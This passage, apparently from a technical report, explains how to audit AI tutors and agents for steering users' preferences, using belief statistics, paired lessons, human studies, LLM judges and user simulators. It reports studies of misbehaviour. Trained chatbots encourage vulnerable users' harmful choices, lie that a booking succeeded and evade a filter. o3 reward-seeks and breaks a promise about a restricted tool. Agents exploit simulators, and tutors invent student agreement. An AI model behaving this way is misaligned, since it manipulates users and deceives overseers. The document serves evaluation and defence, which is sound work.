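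Next the auditor examines the user model's record. If there are equal numbers of both types, the average belief should stay near 50% whatever the teacher says, because correctly updated beliefs do not drift on average. Suppose every lesson ends with the user model 95% sure of one type or the other.

| Teacher | Final belief in hands-on work: story students | Final belief in hands-on work: hands-on students | Mean belief | Mean entropy |
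|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5% | 95% | 50% | 0.199 nats |
| Pushes everyone towards hands-on work | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.199 nats |
| Pushes each student to the opposite type | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.199 nats |

Entropy is the same for all three teachers. The auditor can use the mean to identify the teacher that pushes everyone the same way, but can identify the one that gets every student wrong only by comparing each belief with the student's type.

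The test is fairly sensitive. If an honest teacher's user model misclassifies one student in 20, the mean over 100 students of each type has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A teacher that pushed one story student in ten to 95% would shift the mean by more than four points.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, provide a measure that uses the truth. They simulated conversations such as a seller describing a house to a buyer, and had a language model estimate what the buyer believed before and after. For a single fact, their "belief misalignment" is

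(|truth − final belief| − |truth − starting belief|) / number of the speaker's turns

To apply this measure to a tutor, the auditor puts the user model in the buyer's place and treats the student's type as the fact. It is sensible to drop the division by the number of turns, because dividing would make the same final error look ten times smaller in a ten-turn lesson than in a one-turn lesson. Without the division, the honest teacher in the table scores −0.45 for every student, and the teacher that reverses the types scores +0.45. The teacher that pushes everyone towards hands-on work scores +0.45 with story students and −0.45 with the others. These scores average to zero, so the auditor needs to split this measure by type as well.

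Abdulhai and colleagues compared misalignment with "deceptive regret", an older measure of how far the listener's beliefs move per turn in any direction. If each belief moves in a single step, regret is 0.45 for all three teachers. Over 60 dialogues, misalignment correlated at 0.788 with people's ratings of deceptiveness and regret at 0.738, a gap too small to show clearly which measure is better. The better reason to prefer misalignment is that regret cannot distinguish a listener who is learning from one who is being misled.

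If the true types are unknown, the auditor can use a statistic that He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Martingale Score*. It fits a straight line that predicts the change in a belief from the earlier belief:

b_final − b_early = β₁ b_early + β₀

The slope β₁ is zero for a correct belief, because the current belief doesn't predict which way it will move next. The auditor should take the early belief from about the third turn, because it has to vary between students and may be 50% for all of them at the start.

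The slope detects a teacher that guesses early and then talks each student into the guess. Suppose the belief in hands-on work is 70% or 30% after three turns, and the teacher always drives it to 95% or 5% on the same side. The mean stays at 50%, but the slope is 1.25. With an honest teacher, about 28% of the students at 70% would turn out to be story students and finish at 5%, and the slope would be zero. He et al. applied the statistic to language models reasoning about forecasts, contested opinions and paper reviews. They found positive slopes in all three areas, and these were associated with lower accuracy where they could check the answers. The slope does not detect a uniform push, such as every belief rising by 10 points, which changes only the intercept, β₀.

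A further check detects beliefs that swing back and forth. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains that when people update their beliefs correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief, and the uncertainty of a belief b is b(1 − b). If a belief goes from 50% to 95%, movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.2025. If it then drops to 5%, movement rises to 1.0125, but the total fall in uncertainty is still 0.2025. A teacher trained on InfoGain could produce this pattern with a mean belief of exactly 50%. The check does not catch a teacher that takes everyone straight from 50% to 95%, because movement then equals the fall in uncertainty.

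Noise in the user model affects both statistics. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) addresses this problem in tests on language-model agents. If the beliefs at the third turn should be 70% or 30% and the user model adds random errors of about 10 points, the slope for an honest teacher is −0.2 instead of zero, because an estimate that is too high tends to fall afterwards. Averaging several runs of the user model on each transcript reduces the error.

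Students who quit can also shift the mean. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, people came back less often after seeing articles that did not interest them, and the audience usually ended up with only one type of user. Suppose 40 of a tutor's 50 story students leave and all 50 hands-on students stay. Among the remaining students, the mean belief is 80% for hands-on work, even if every belief favors the student's actual type. Krueger and colleagues measured changes in people's interests separately from changes in who used the service. An auditor can do the same by keeping the last recorded belief for every student who left and reporting how many of each type left.

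### Change only the stated preference

The beliefs may be accurate even if the teacher ignores them. To find out whether the teacher responds to what students ask for, the auditor runs pairs of lessons that have the same topic and opening but differ in one sentence. In one lesson the student says, "I like listening to stories," and in the other, "I like doing experiments." The student then gives the same neutral replies in both, such as "Okay" and "What comes next?", so any consistent difference in the teacher's later turns comes from the stated preference.

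The auditor also needs pairs in which both students state the same preference, to measure how much lessons vary by chance. The result is bad if lessons for students with different preferences differ no more than the lessons in those pairs. Plotting the difference turn by turn also helps, because a teacher might welcome the idea of a story in its second turn but return to playdough by its fifth.

Word lists are a quick way to score the pairs. *When Context Changes* (2026) uses one for 1,200 dialogues in which users change preferences such as a favourite kind of music. A program, rather than a language model, checks each answer against 21 possible values. In some of the dialogues, the user later mentions the old preference without returning to it. A tutor should be tested the same way, because a student who asked for a story and then mentions playdough has not necessarily changed their mind.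 But teaching styles are harder to recognise this way than kinds of music. "Build a story" and "build a model" share a verb, and Wan and colleagues' Acc teacher talked about stories throughout a lesson that hardly mentioned photosynthesis.

Another useful pair keeps the teacher's proposal the same and changes the student's answer, as in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026). The teacher suggests playdough, and the student says either "Sure" or "I'd rather have the story". If the teacher goes ahead with playdough in both cases, it is overriding refusals. The paper also includes controls that put the whole task in a single message, which separate the difficulty of the task from the effects of the conversation. Here, the control would be a single message asking the teacher to explain the heart through a story. A teacher that still uses playdough may be unable to teach through stories,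 which calls for a different remedy.

Real students often do not state a preference. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines 31 settings for how simulated users like to interact with an agent, and tells the users to show their preference without naming it. For instance, a user who likes a fast pace may put the whole request into one short message. In a lesson, a child who keeps asking what happened to the red blood cell next is probably enjoying the story. Pairs of this kind test whether the teacher notices such signals as well as direct requests.

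Fixed replies make the comparison clean, but they prevent the teacher from changing what the student says. A teacher could pass this test by starting with a story for every student who asks for one, and then persuade most of them to switch.

### Ask before and after the lesson

Measuring that kind of persuasion requires people, because a simulated student's type stays in its prompt. Students rate their preference before the lesson on a form that the teacher cannot see, say from 0 for stories to 10 for hands-on work. The auditor assigns them at random to the trained teacher or to a control teacher that covers the same material without proposing a style. Where the trained teacher would suggest an experiment, the control asks, "How would you like to go on?" Everyone fills in the form again afterwards. The effect of the trained teacher's proposals is

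(after − before, trained teacher) − (after − before, control)

If the average rises from 4.0 to 6.5 with the trained teacher and from 4.0 to 4.5 with the control, the effect is 2.0 points. The auditor should also compute the effect separately for students who started on each side of the scale, since shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

The choice of control matters because neutral conversations also influence people. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate from 0 to 10 whether feminism has gone too far. Some then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views without an AI. A model told to hold that feminism has not gone far enough moved people 0.96 points in that direction, and one told to hold the opposite view moved them 0.38 points the other way. A model with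 no assigned position still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". An auditor who compares the trained teacher only with a neutral one therefore measures only the influence it has beyond the neutral teacher's. Adding a group that has no conversation would show the trained teacher's total influence.

The auditor should also measure preferences both right after the lesson and the next day, because a tutor's influence could fade quickly and still spoil the lesson. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) found a short-lived influence in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 Americans to write advice on three dilemmas, such as whether somebody should take a better job away from their partner. For the second dilemma, most of them discussed the case with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything, and the rest read a fixed AI-written text. On a six-point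 questionnaire, those who talked to a model gave personal interests 0.31 to 0.43 points more weight than the readers did. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost vanished.

People who are asked the same question twice may stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Frantzi and colleagues placed their question alongside two unrelated ones to reduce this effect, and Rahman and colleagues used different questionnaire items each time.

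Asking users whether they liked the agent is not a reliable test for steering. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, people's ratings of the AI did not predict whose priorities had moved. Frantzi and colleagues found that flattering, accommodating behaviour made the model seem more persuasive but had no detectable link with changes of opinion. Usage figures are no more reliable. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still score well if the person stayed engaged.

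A before-and-after test can show that the teacher's proposals changed students' preferences, but not whether the teacher gave good or misleading reasons. It also misses cases where students went along with experiments but still prefer stories, so that only the record of their preferences is wrong.

### Score the transcript again without the agent's words

The auditor scores the same transcript with and without the teacher's lines to see how much of the user model's certainty comes from the teacher. In the photosynthesis lesson from the July 2025 text, for example, only the first of the student's eight replies contains a preference: "I like stories and games." The rest are remarks such as "I'm all for it!" and "Sure, I'm ready." The student's lines alone give the user model no good reason to favour hands-on work. If it favours hands-on work when the teacher's lines are included, the teacher's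 words are responsible.

Deleting the teacher's lines also removes information that the user model needs. For example, it can't interpret the answer "The second one" without the question that offered the choice. The user model will therefore lose some certainty even when the teacher is honest, so the auditor should compare the drop for an honest teacher with the drop for the trained one. If hiding the teacher's lines lowers the average belief from 95% to 85% for the honest teacher and from 95% to 55% for the trained one, the extra 30 points are a reason to suspect steering. A less drastic version of the test keeps the teacher's open questions and hides only its proposals and its statements about what anybody prefers.

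The auditor should repeat the scoring with a second user model, preferably from a different developer. Frantzi and colleagues did this when they used Gemini to label conversations that GPT-4o had produced. The second model should also be able to answer that the student has not shown a preference. In the teaching task, the prompt for the user model offers only "hands-on activities" and "story telling". For the exercise task, Wan and colleagues built a more careful version with questions about things such as whether the user has an injury or likes the outdoors, and they allowed "Unknown" as an answer. When the answer is "Unknown", the program uses a preset probability, such as 25% for an injury.

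If the second model is much less certain than the first, or favours the other type, the policy may have learned to exploit the first. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because both might mistake a polite "Okay" for a preference. The auditor can check for this by writing a few transcripts in which a student asks for a story and then merely agrees to experiments, and seeing whether either model changes which type it favours.

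Hiding the teacher's lines does not help when the student has adopted them. In the playdough lesson, the student says, "I learn best when I can actually do things." That sentence would remain after the teacher's lines were deleted, and any user model without the earlier context would infer that it was true.

### Read the lessons

Some faults are obvious to a person but hard to detect with any score. The auditor should therefore read the lessons in which the final belief contradicts the student's first request, along with a random sample of all lessons, which is needed to estimate how common a fault is. If 5% of lessons contained an invented preference, a random sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such lesson.

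Invented agreement often appears in short phrases such as "too", "as you said" and "since you like", which imply that the student has already expressed something. The reader can check whether the student did. Leading questions also need checking. The coding scheme of Frantzi and colleagues includes questions that take a premise for granted and guide the person to confirm it, such as asking a student which experiment they would like when they have not asked for one. It also covers changing the subject to avoid an objection and reframing what the person said. But the model reframed people's points in 98% of the conversations, so finding an example is weak evidence. It is more useful to measure how much more often the trained teacher does it than the baseline.

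Lines written on the student's behalf are easier to count, because the program records which model produced each piece of text. The photosynthesis teacher invented other student lines besides "I prefer interactive learning!" It followed its proposal of a role-playing simulation with "That's an awesome idea!" and its proposal to build a model with "That's brilliant!" A user model that reads the transcript could mistake both for the student's approval.

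At the end of both that lesson and the DiffLogAcc lesson, the simulated student thanks the teacher and then adds "You're welcome," which looks like the teacher's reply. The simulated student never received a curiosity reward, so something else must have caused these lines, and perhaps the teacher's similar lines too. An auditor should report such lines as a fault whatever the cause, but should blame the reward only if reinforcement learning made them more common.

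## What automatic judges and average scores miss

Reading lessons takes time, so developers usually look at an automatic score first. Wan and colleagues scored both conversation quality and personalisation with an LLM judge, a language model that compares two conversations and picks the better one. The table shows how often two teachers with entropy rewards beat the baseline on each measure.

| Teacher | What the judge compared | Story students | Hands-on students |
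|---|---|---|---|
| Ent, April 2025 | Personalisation | 0.5% | 96% |
| Ent, April 2025 | Conversation quality | 65.5% | 64% |
| DiffEnt, July 2025 | Personalisation | 0% | 96% |
| DiffEnt, July 2025 | Conversation quality | 35% | 34% |

Quality scores alone are not enough to tell which students received the kind of lesson they wanted. The April Ent teacher's lessons almost never suited story students better than the baseline's did, yet its quality score was 1.5 points higher with story students than with hands-on students. With 200 comparisons for each type of student, the standard error of that difference would be almost 5 points, so the two scores are effectively equal. The July DiffEnt teacher lost most of its quality comparisons, but about equally with both types.

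### Two questions about the same lesson

The difference comes from the prompts. The personalisation prompt includes the student's true preference, and the judge picks the teacher that served it better. The quality prompt omits the preference, and the judge assesses clarity, enthusiasm, participation and the student's freedom to challenge the teacher.

The student's request for stories is still in the transcript, but the quality prompt gives the judge no reason to penalize the teacher for not following it. Steering can even produce what the prompt asks for. When the student in the photosynthesis lesson answers a proposal with "I'm all for it!", the reply looks like eager participation. A teacher who argued with a reluctant student might lose marks for discouraging a challenge, but if the teacher gets the student to agree at once, the transcript contains no challenge.

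Outside a simulation, the developer often doesn't know the student's true preference and may give the judge the user model's final belief instead. For the April Ent teacher, that would label nearly every student as hands-on. The story students also got hands-on lessons, so the judge would probably prefer those lessons about 96% of the time, as it did for real hands-on students. The average personalisation score would double from 48% to about 96% without any change in the teaching. Recording each student's preference before the lesson avoids this problem.

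### An unstable score

The Ent teacher beat all five of its rivals on conversation quality in the April version, but it won only 26.6% of its quality comparisons with the baseline in the July version. A developer who chose by quality would have picked this teacher in April and rejected it in July, although in both versions it served hands-on students well and failed story students.

The fall of about 38 points is far too large to come from the choice of test lessons, so the teacher, the baseline or both must have changed between the versions. Quality scores, whether high or low, are therefore a poor guide to whether an agent is steering.

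Another, smaller problem with the July tables is that some paired win rates don't add up to 100%, even though one teacher's wins should be the other's losses. One possible cause is that LLM judges tend to favour whichever response they read first. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) describes this bias and counters it by randomising the order. Suppose two teachers are equally good, but the judge picks the first lesson 55% of the time. If each teacher's figure comes from comparisons in which its own lesson came first, both score 55% and the pair adds up to 110%. The quality prompt includes an instruction to ignore the order, but the judge may not follow it.

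Separate samples of lessons or misprints could also explain the mismatch. In Shani and colleagues' results with Gemini Ultra as the judge, one pair of win rates is 6.9% and 95.1%. This is probably a misprint, since the other 11 pairs add up to exactly 100%. Differences of a few points in the July tables are weak evidence either way, but a bias of 5 points is much too small to explain a split between 0% and 96%.

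### How an average hides the students who lose

The personalisation score identifies steering only if the developer looks at each type of student separately. Let s be the share of hands-on students among an agent's users. With the April Ent teacher's win rates, the average is

0.96s + 0.005(1 − s)

This gives 48% when half the users are hands-on students and 77% when 80% of them are, although the teacher is the same and fails almost every story student in both cases. In a test on live users, the majority counts for more because it is larger, much as high-income families did in the college chatbot example.

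An average can also put a teacher who steers above one who adapts. Weighting the July win rates for each type of student by the mix of users gives the following averages:

| Teacher | 50% hands-on students | 80% hands-on students | 95% hands-on students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ent | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| DiffLogAcc | 76% | 77% | 78% |
| Acc | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Ent has a higher average than DiffLogAcc when more than about 77% of users are hands-on students, and a higher average than Acc when more than 92% are. In a school with 10,000 students, 95% of them hands-on, Ent would have the highest average even though it serves the other 500 students worse than the baseline in every comparison. Reporting the lowest rate for any group next to the average would show this, since Ent's lowest rate is zero whatever the mix of students.

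Combining different scores creates a similar problem. The April Ent teacher averaged about 65% on quality and 48% on personalisation. Weighting these equally gives an overall score of 56.5%, which suggests a modest improvement on the baseline.

### When training and testing use the same standard

The quality score is also not fully independent of training, because the language model that labelled lessons for the task reward used the same prompt as the quality judge. Training therefore pushes the teacher towards lessons that satisfy the same prompt used to test them. If that prompt omits something that matters to students, neither the reward nor the test will penalise lessons that lack it.

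This also affects the comparison with the baseline, which was trained only on the task reward, while every other teacher was also trained on a curiosity reward. Any added goal, even a good one, would probably lower quality somewhat as measured by this prompt. The July DiffEnt teacher's low score doesn't necessarily mean that its students had worse lessons.

Shani and colleagues write that the true goal in their teaching task is to match the preferences of the language model that acts as judge "rather than a human rater", and that a human evaluation would only be a proxy for this. The choice suits their purpose of comparing training algorithms, because algorithms can be compared by how close they get to any fixed target, but it gives no reason to think that the target is what students need.

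They also used a cheaper judge, Flan-T5 XL, for most of their comparisons, after checking that its verdicts correlated with Gemini Ultra's. The two judges gave the same ranking of the four methods they both compared. Such agreement is useful evidence that a verdict doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but two judges with the same instructions can easily miss the same thing.

The choice of checkpoints is also circular. Wan and colleagues first selected saved copies of the teacher by curiosity reward, so they may have discarded an honest copy before comparing quality. The quality comparison can't correct for this because it rates lessons for both types of student in the same way.

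Choosing the best of several scores also inflates the winner's score. Suppose five copies are equally good, and each has an independent test of 200 comparisons with a standard error of 3.5 points. The highest score will on average be about 4 points above that copy's true rate. Testing the chosen copy on a fresh set of comparisons removes this error.

### Manipulation that standard benchmarks missed

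An earlier experiment shows how harmful a model can become through training without its scores changing noticeably. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The model began encouraging them within a few rounds of training.

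The researchers then made only 2% of the users exploitable in this way, with hints in their descriptions that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users and still gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. This is a kind of personalisation, since the model infers what sort of person it is talking to and adapts to what that person would rate highly. Adapting this way earned it more reward, whatever the effect on the user.

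Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The scores often did not change even when every user in training had been exploitable. When only 2% were exploitable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original model's. General benchmarks are unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so it probably won't appear during testing.

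Even a test that included such users could miss the problem if it reported only an average. Suppose a judge prefers the trained model in 60% of conversations with ordinary users but in none with the 2% who are exploitable. The average is 58.8%, and a test would need thousands of conversations to reliably distinguish that from 60%.

As one attempted remedy, the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, in some runs as much as 75% of it. Benchmark scores improved, but the therapy chatbot stayed about as harmful as before. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have wrongly concluded that the remedy worked.

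In one experiment, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations from the training data. It detected open encouragement of drug use or violence well, but was worse at detecting subtle influence. In a travel-booking setting, the booking tool failed, and users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted it. Without the filter, the assistant learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to steer users away from the trip in ways the filter missed, such as asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

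These results come from simulated users and from models that are now far behind the best ones, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how well current judges perform. Research published in 2026 has tested newer judges more directly on personalisation.

### What newer judges reward and overlook

Automatic judges repeatedly mistake responses that sound personalised for ones that are. *APM* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model, Qwen3.5-27B, was told to write as though it knew the user well but was given no information about the user. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then rated how personal the responses were. When this judge had no profile of the user either, the instruction raised the score by 369%. Giving the judge a profile reduced the effect but did not remove it.

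The playdough teacher's claim to share the student's preference looks much like this fake personalisation, so a judge that isn't given the student's true type might reward it as a sign of attention. The claim could then raise both the user model's certainty and the evaluation score.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a related error, in which judges reward a response for mentioning a fact about the user even if the mention changes nothing else. People may find such responses robotic or intrusive. Not every judge made this error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated responses with explicit mentions lower, and GPT-5.4 rated them only slightly lower, which was closer to how people rated them. Models that made more such mentions in their own writing also tended to reward them more as judges (correlation 0.90). The reported p-value of 0.04 implies that this correlation is based on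 only about five models, but it is still a reason to avoid judging an agent with a closely related model.

Judges also overlook cases where an agent ignores what it knows about the user, which is closer to what happened to the story students. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), two people and several language models judged the same 100 scenarios, 36 of which contained this error. Each person recognised 34 of the 36 errors (94.4%), and the best model recognised 23 (63.9%). In the main experiment, judges mistook 26.6% of the responses with this error for the opposite one, using too much personal information. A judge might make that mistake with the playdough lesson, since the teacher keeps referring to what the student likes while ignoring what the student asked for.

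A high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In the same benchmark, a rule that called every response too personal would correctly identify 67.7% of all errors, but it would also mislabel every correct response. An auditor who tests a judge on steered lessons should therefore include many unsteered ones.

Predicting what a particular person will like is harder still. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested this with real users of a system that writes personalised research reports. For every output a user disliked, the test included two the same user liked, one of them chosen for its similar style, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. Four LLM judges did no better than this kind of baseline, although they could see the same papers and highlights as the users, and six worked examples.

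### Agents that learn what the judge wants

A more capable agent could defeat even a well-designed judge by working out what the judge rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but the model answers 4 because stray text next to the request reveals that the grader rewards even numbers.

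Simple tests of this sort are unreliable because a model may suspect a trap and behave well for that reason. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, these described graders that reward finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, the two preferences were the other way round. If f is the behaviour of interest, the measure is

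grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants it and the leaders do not − rate of f when the leaders want it and the grader does not

In one test, o3 promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Højmark and colleagues found that a version from late in o3's training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that they reward honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 as reinforcement learning continued. Both versions came from a run without safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that the public used.

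The researchers also checked the method by training three models to please a known party: the user, the grader or the company's leaders. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

If a model behaves well because it expects a grader to reward it, a good score doesn't show how it will behave when nobody is grading. Nothing suggests that the teachers of Wan and colleagues were reward-seeking in this way, but a developer who trains a stronger tutor faces both this problem and the judge's failure to detect steering. Giving the judge the student's true type lets it detect steering, but doesn't help if the tutor recognises the test, tells the simulated student a story, and goes back to suggesting playdough to real children.

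An auditor with access to the tutor's weights could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues. One copy of the tutor would learn that graders reward following a student's request and that the school wants every student's profile settled quickly. The other would learn the reverse. Both copies would then teach students who ask for stories. If the first copy tells far more stories than the second, whether the tutor follows requests depends on what it believes graders reward.

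### Giving the judge the right label and question

LLM judges do well when they have a reliable description of the user and a question that can be answered from the transcript. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students compared pairs of responses to the same query and chose the one that was more personalised and useful for a given profile. An LLM judge agreed with the human majority in 90.14% of 419 judgements, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a GPT-4.1 judge and human annotators followed the same guidelines and reached 0.87 on a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily.

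These results do not contradict the failure to predict what users of research reports would like, because the graduate students were not the people in the profiles. Both they and the judge were deciding whether a response matched a description, which is easier than knowing whether the person described would be satisfied. A match with the description is often enough to detect steering. If the record from before the lesson shows that a student likes stories, a judge can tell whether the teacher told one. This is why the personalisation prompt exposed the one-sided lessons so clearly.

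Asking a judge narrow questions should also work better than asking it to rate the personalisation overall. *APM* uses its results to argue for a judge that scores each of a user's preferences separately. For a tutor, useful questions would include whether the student asked for an activity before the teacher proposed it, and whether the teacher attributed a preference to the student that the student had not expressed. A person can check the answers against the transcript line by line without knowing the student's true type. For the playdough lesson, a correct judge would answer no to the first question and yes to the second, however lively the conversation was.

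## Whether simulated users react as people do

A judge given the right label can check whether a simulated student got a story, but it can't check whether a real child would have behaved like that student. Wan and colleagues trained and tested their teachers on a simulated student that, in the published lessons, asks for stories once and then welcomes almost everything the teacher proposes. If children are less agreeable, this could mislead a developer. Steering is easier to learn with a compliant student than with people, and such a student doesn't show the objections and annoyance that would alert the developer to a problem.

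### How a compliant student changes training

Suppose half of the students like stories and half like hands-on work, and the teacher proposes experiments to everyone and keeps going. Hands-on students, and story students who go along, leave the user model 95% sure of hands-on work, which is worth 0.495 nats. Story students who keep objecting leave it with conflicting evidence, at 60%, which is worth only 0.020. If a is the share of story students who go along, the average certainty is

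0.5 × 0.495 + 0.5 × [0.495a + 0.020(1 − a)] ≈ 0.258 + 0.238a

As in the earlier examples, the reward for an honest question is 0.368 nats, so steering gets a higher reward only if more than about 47% of story students agree. The reward for steering is 0.48 nats with a simulated student that agrees 95% of the time. It would be 0.33 nats with children who agree 30% of the time, so training with them would favour the honest question.

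The result also depends on how strongly an objection counts as evidence in the user model. If every objection counted as clear evidence for stories, the teacher would get as much reward from a refusal as from agreement. The record would then be right, but the story students would still be sitting through experiments.

Some steering works even if the student isn't agreeable, because the teacher's own words can mislead the user model. A more realistic student would help in these cases only by contradicting the teacher. The experiments by Wan and colleagues probably exaggerate how easily a teacher can lead a student. They cannot show whether a teacher can change a student, because the simulated student's type is fixed.

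### Where simulated users differ from people

The largest comparison is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It uses τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles requests from the customers of a shop or an airline. Normally a language model plays the customer from written instructions. The researchers gave the instructions for 165 tasks to 451 adults and 31 simulators, and kept the agent the same. The comparison suits the teaching task because the people, like the simulated student, were pursuing an assigned goal.

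The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. One simulator, GPT-4o, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, while people were polite in 15.3%. It changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people, often by offering the agent something else to try where a person might have complained. These rates come from word lists and patterns applied to every turn, so they don't show what provoked each reaction. When GPT-5.1 rated the finished conversations, it gave higher scores than the human customers did for willingness to use the agent again, so a developer who relied on such ratings would miss some of the customers' annoyance.

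Simulated users are not always easier for agents than people are. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of the shop tasks, grouped into six levels of difficulty by how often an agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people in the United States. But on tasks where it had never succeeded, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Chance explains part of this second gap, since an agent that can do a task one time in five will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time.

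In the same study, the simulator matched one group of people and misrepresented another. The six levels run evenly from 0% to 100%, so the average with simulated customers was 50%. The average was 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulated student could likewise match children who go along with most things but misrepresent those who don't. Results also depend on which model simulates the user. With the same agent on the full set of shop tasks, Seshadri and colleagues measured 67.0% success when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

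### Giving up a preference

Customer-service tasks provide little evidence of whether users keep a preference when the agent offers something else. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) give more relevant examples in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They replayed real sessions in which people had asked agents to make things such as apps and images, with a simulator in the person's place. One person had repeatedly asked for an image of a payment card in 8K resolution. The simulator's instructions included this requirement, and it detected that the agent's image was much smaller, but it wrote, "I will not insist on 8K now," and approved the image. In another session, the simulator called the result "perfect" both when the agent delivered a logo and a banner and when it delivered only text prompts for making them.

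The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such leniency is. To test whether existing scores for simulators would detect it, the researchers planted ten faults, including an instruction to approve work despite errors, and compared the faulty simulators with normal ones. Two published sets of scores each detected six faults, a third detected five, and the scores from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. The best score from the VISTA toolkit almost always ranked a group of lenient simulators above a group of normal ones. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a new set of scores that detected all ten faults. But when only half of a group was lenient, the new set's scores for group behaviour did no better than chance at telling that group from a normal one.

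A simulator's instructions can be wrong before the conversation starts. In the same study, a language model wrote each user's profile from the original session. One user had asked for accurate speech software that would run on an ordinary processor, and the agent had picked two programs. The profile listed both programs as the user's requirements. A developer who builds simulated students from old lessons could repeat this mistake. If a teacher had talked a child into doing experiments, the simulated child would prefer them from the start.

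Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, identify one cause of passive behaviour in simulated users. They replayed 89 recorded coding sessions with new agents and several designs of simulated user. One design gives the simulator the real user's later messages and the conditions for sending each one. When the new agent took a different course from the recorded one, no message fitted, and the simulator mostly accepted what the agent did or told it to continue. This happened at least once in 96.1% of replays, but in only 5.62% with their own design, which tracks what the user wants and what would satisfy them. A prompt that specifies how a student likes to learn, but not how to respond when the teacher offers something else, may leave a similar gap.

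A simulator that rarely gives passive replies can still be unrealistic. Kim and colleagues also replayed each session with two agents, one told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and one told to avoid them. With a realistic user, the second agent should get a better score, which combines the goals it met with the number of messages it needed. With their simulator, the second agent won 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With another simulator, which was passive in only 3.37% of replays, it won 50.6%, about what chance would produce.

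### Agents that exploit a predictable simulator

The simulator faults described so far don't depend on what the agent does, but an agent trained with reinforcement learning can also learn to exploit them. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an agent on customer-service and similar tasks, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the user. The only difference was the simulator's temperature, which controls how varied its replies are and was set to 0.1 for one copy and 1.0 for the other.

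The agent trained with the more predictable user earned more reward during training, and earned it sooner. When a different model, GPT-4.1, played the user, that agent's score on shop tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, though its score stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user. The agent trained with the more varied user earned less reward during training, but its score with GPT-4.1 didn't collapse and eventually passed the other agent's.

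Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking" and suggest that the agent had found phrasings that drew extra hints from the simulator. They infer this from the score curves. The agent might instead have lost the ability to handle other ways of talking. Either explanation is a reason for caution in the teaching task. A grounded reward wouldn't remove the problem, because the reward here already depended on the agent making the correct changes to a database.

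Temperature can directly affect how often a simulated user complies. To apply a temperature T, a language model raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Suppose a simulated student answers a proposal with one word, and at a temperature of 1.0 it accepts 80% of the time and refuses 20% of the time, so the odds of accepting are 4 to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The effect is less exact in real replies, which involve many words, but a low temperature can still make a student that usually agrees do so almost always.

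Restoring the temperature to 1.0 would only bring the refusal rate back to 20%. If real children refuse 70% of the time, the simulated student would still be far too agreeable, however varied its wording. Testing the teacher with another company's model as the student would show whether the teacher relies on behavior specific to one simulator, but not whether it relies on behavior that both models share.

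### Training simulators to be more realistic

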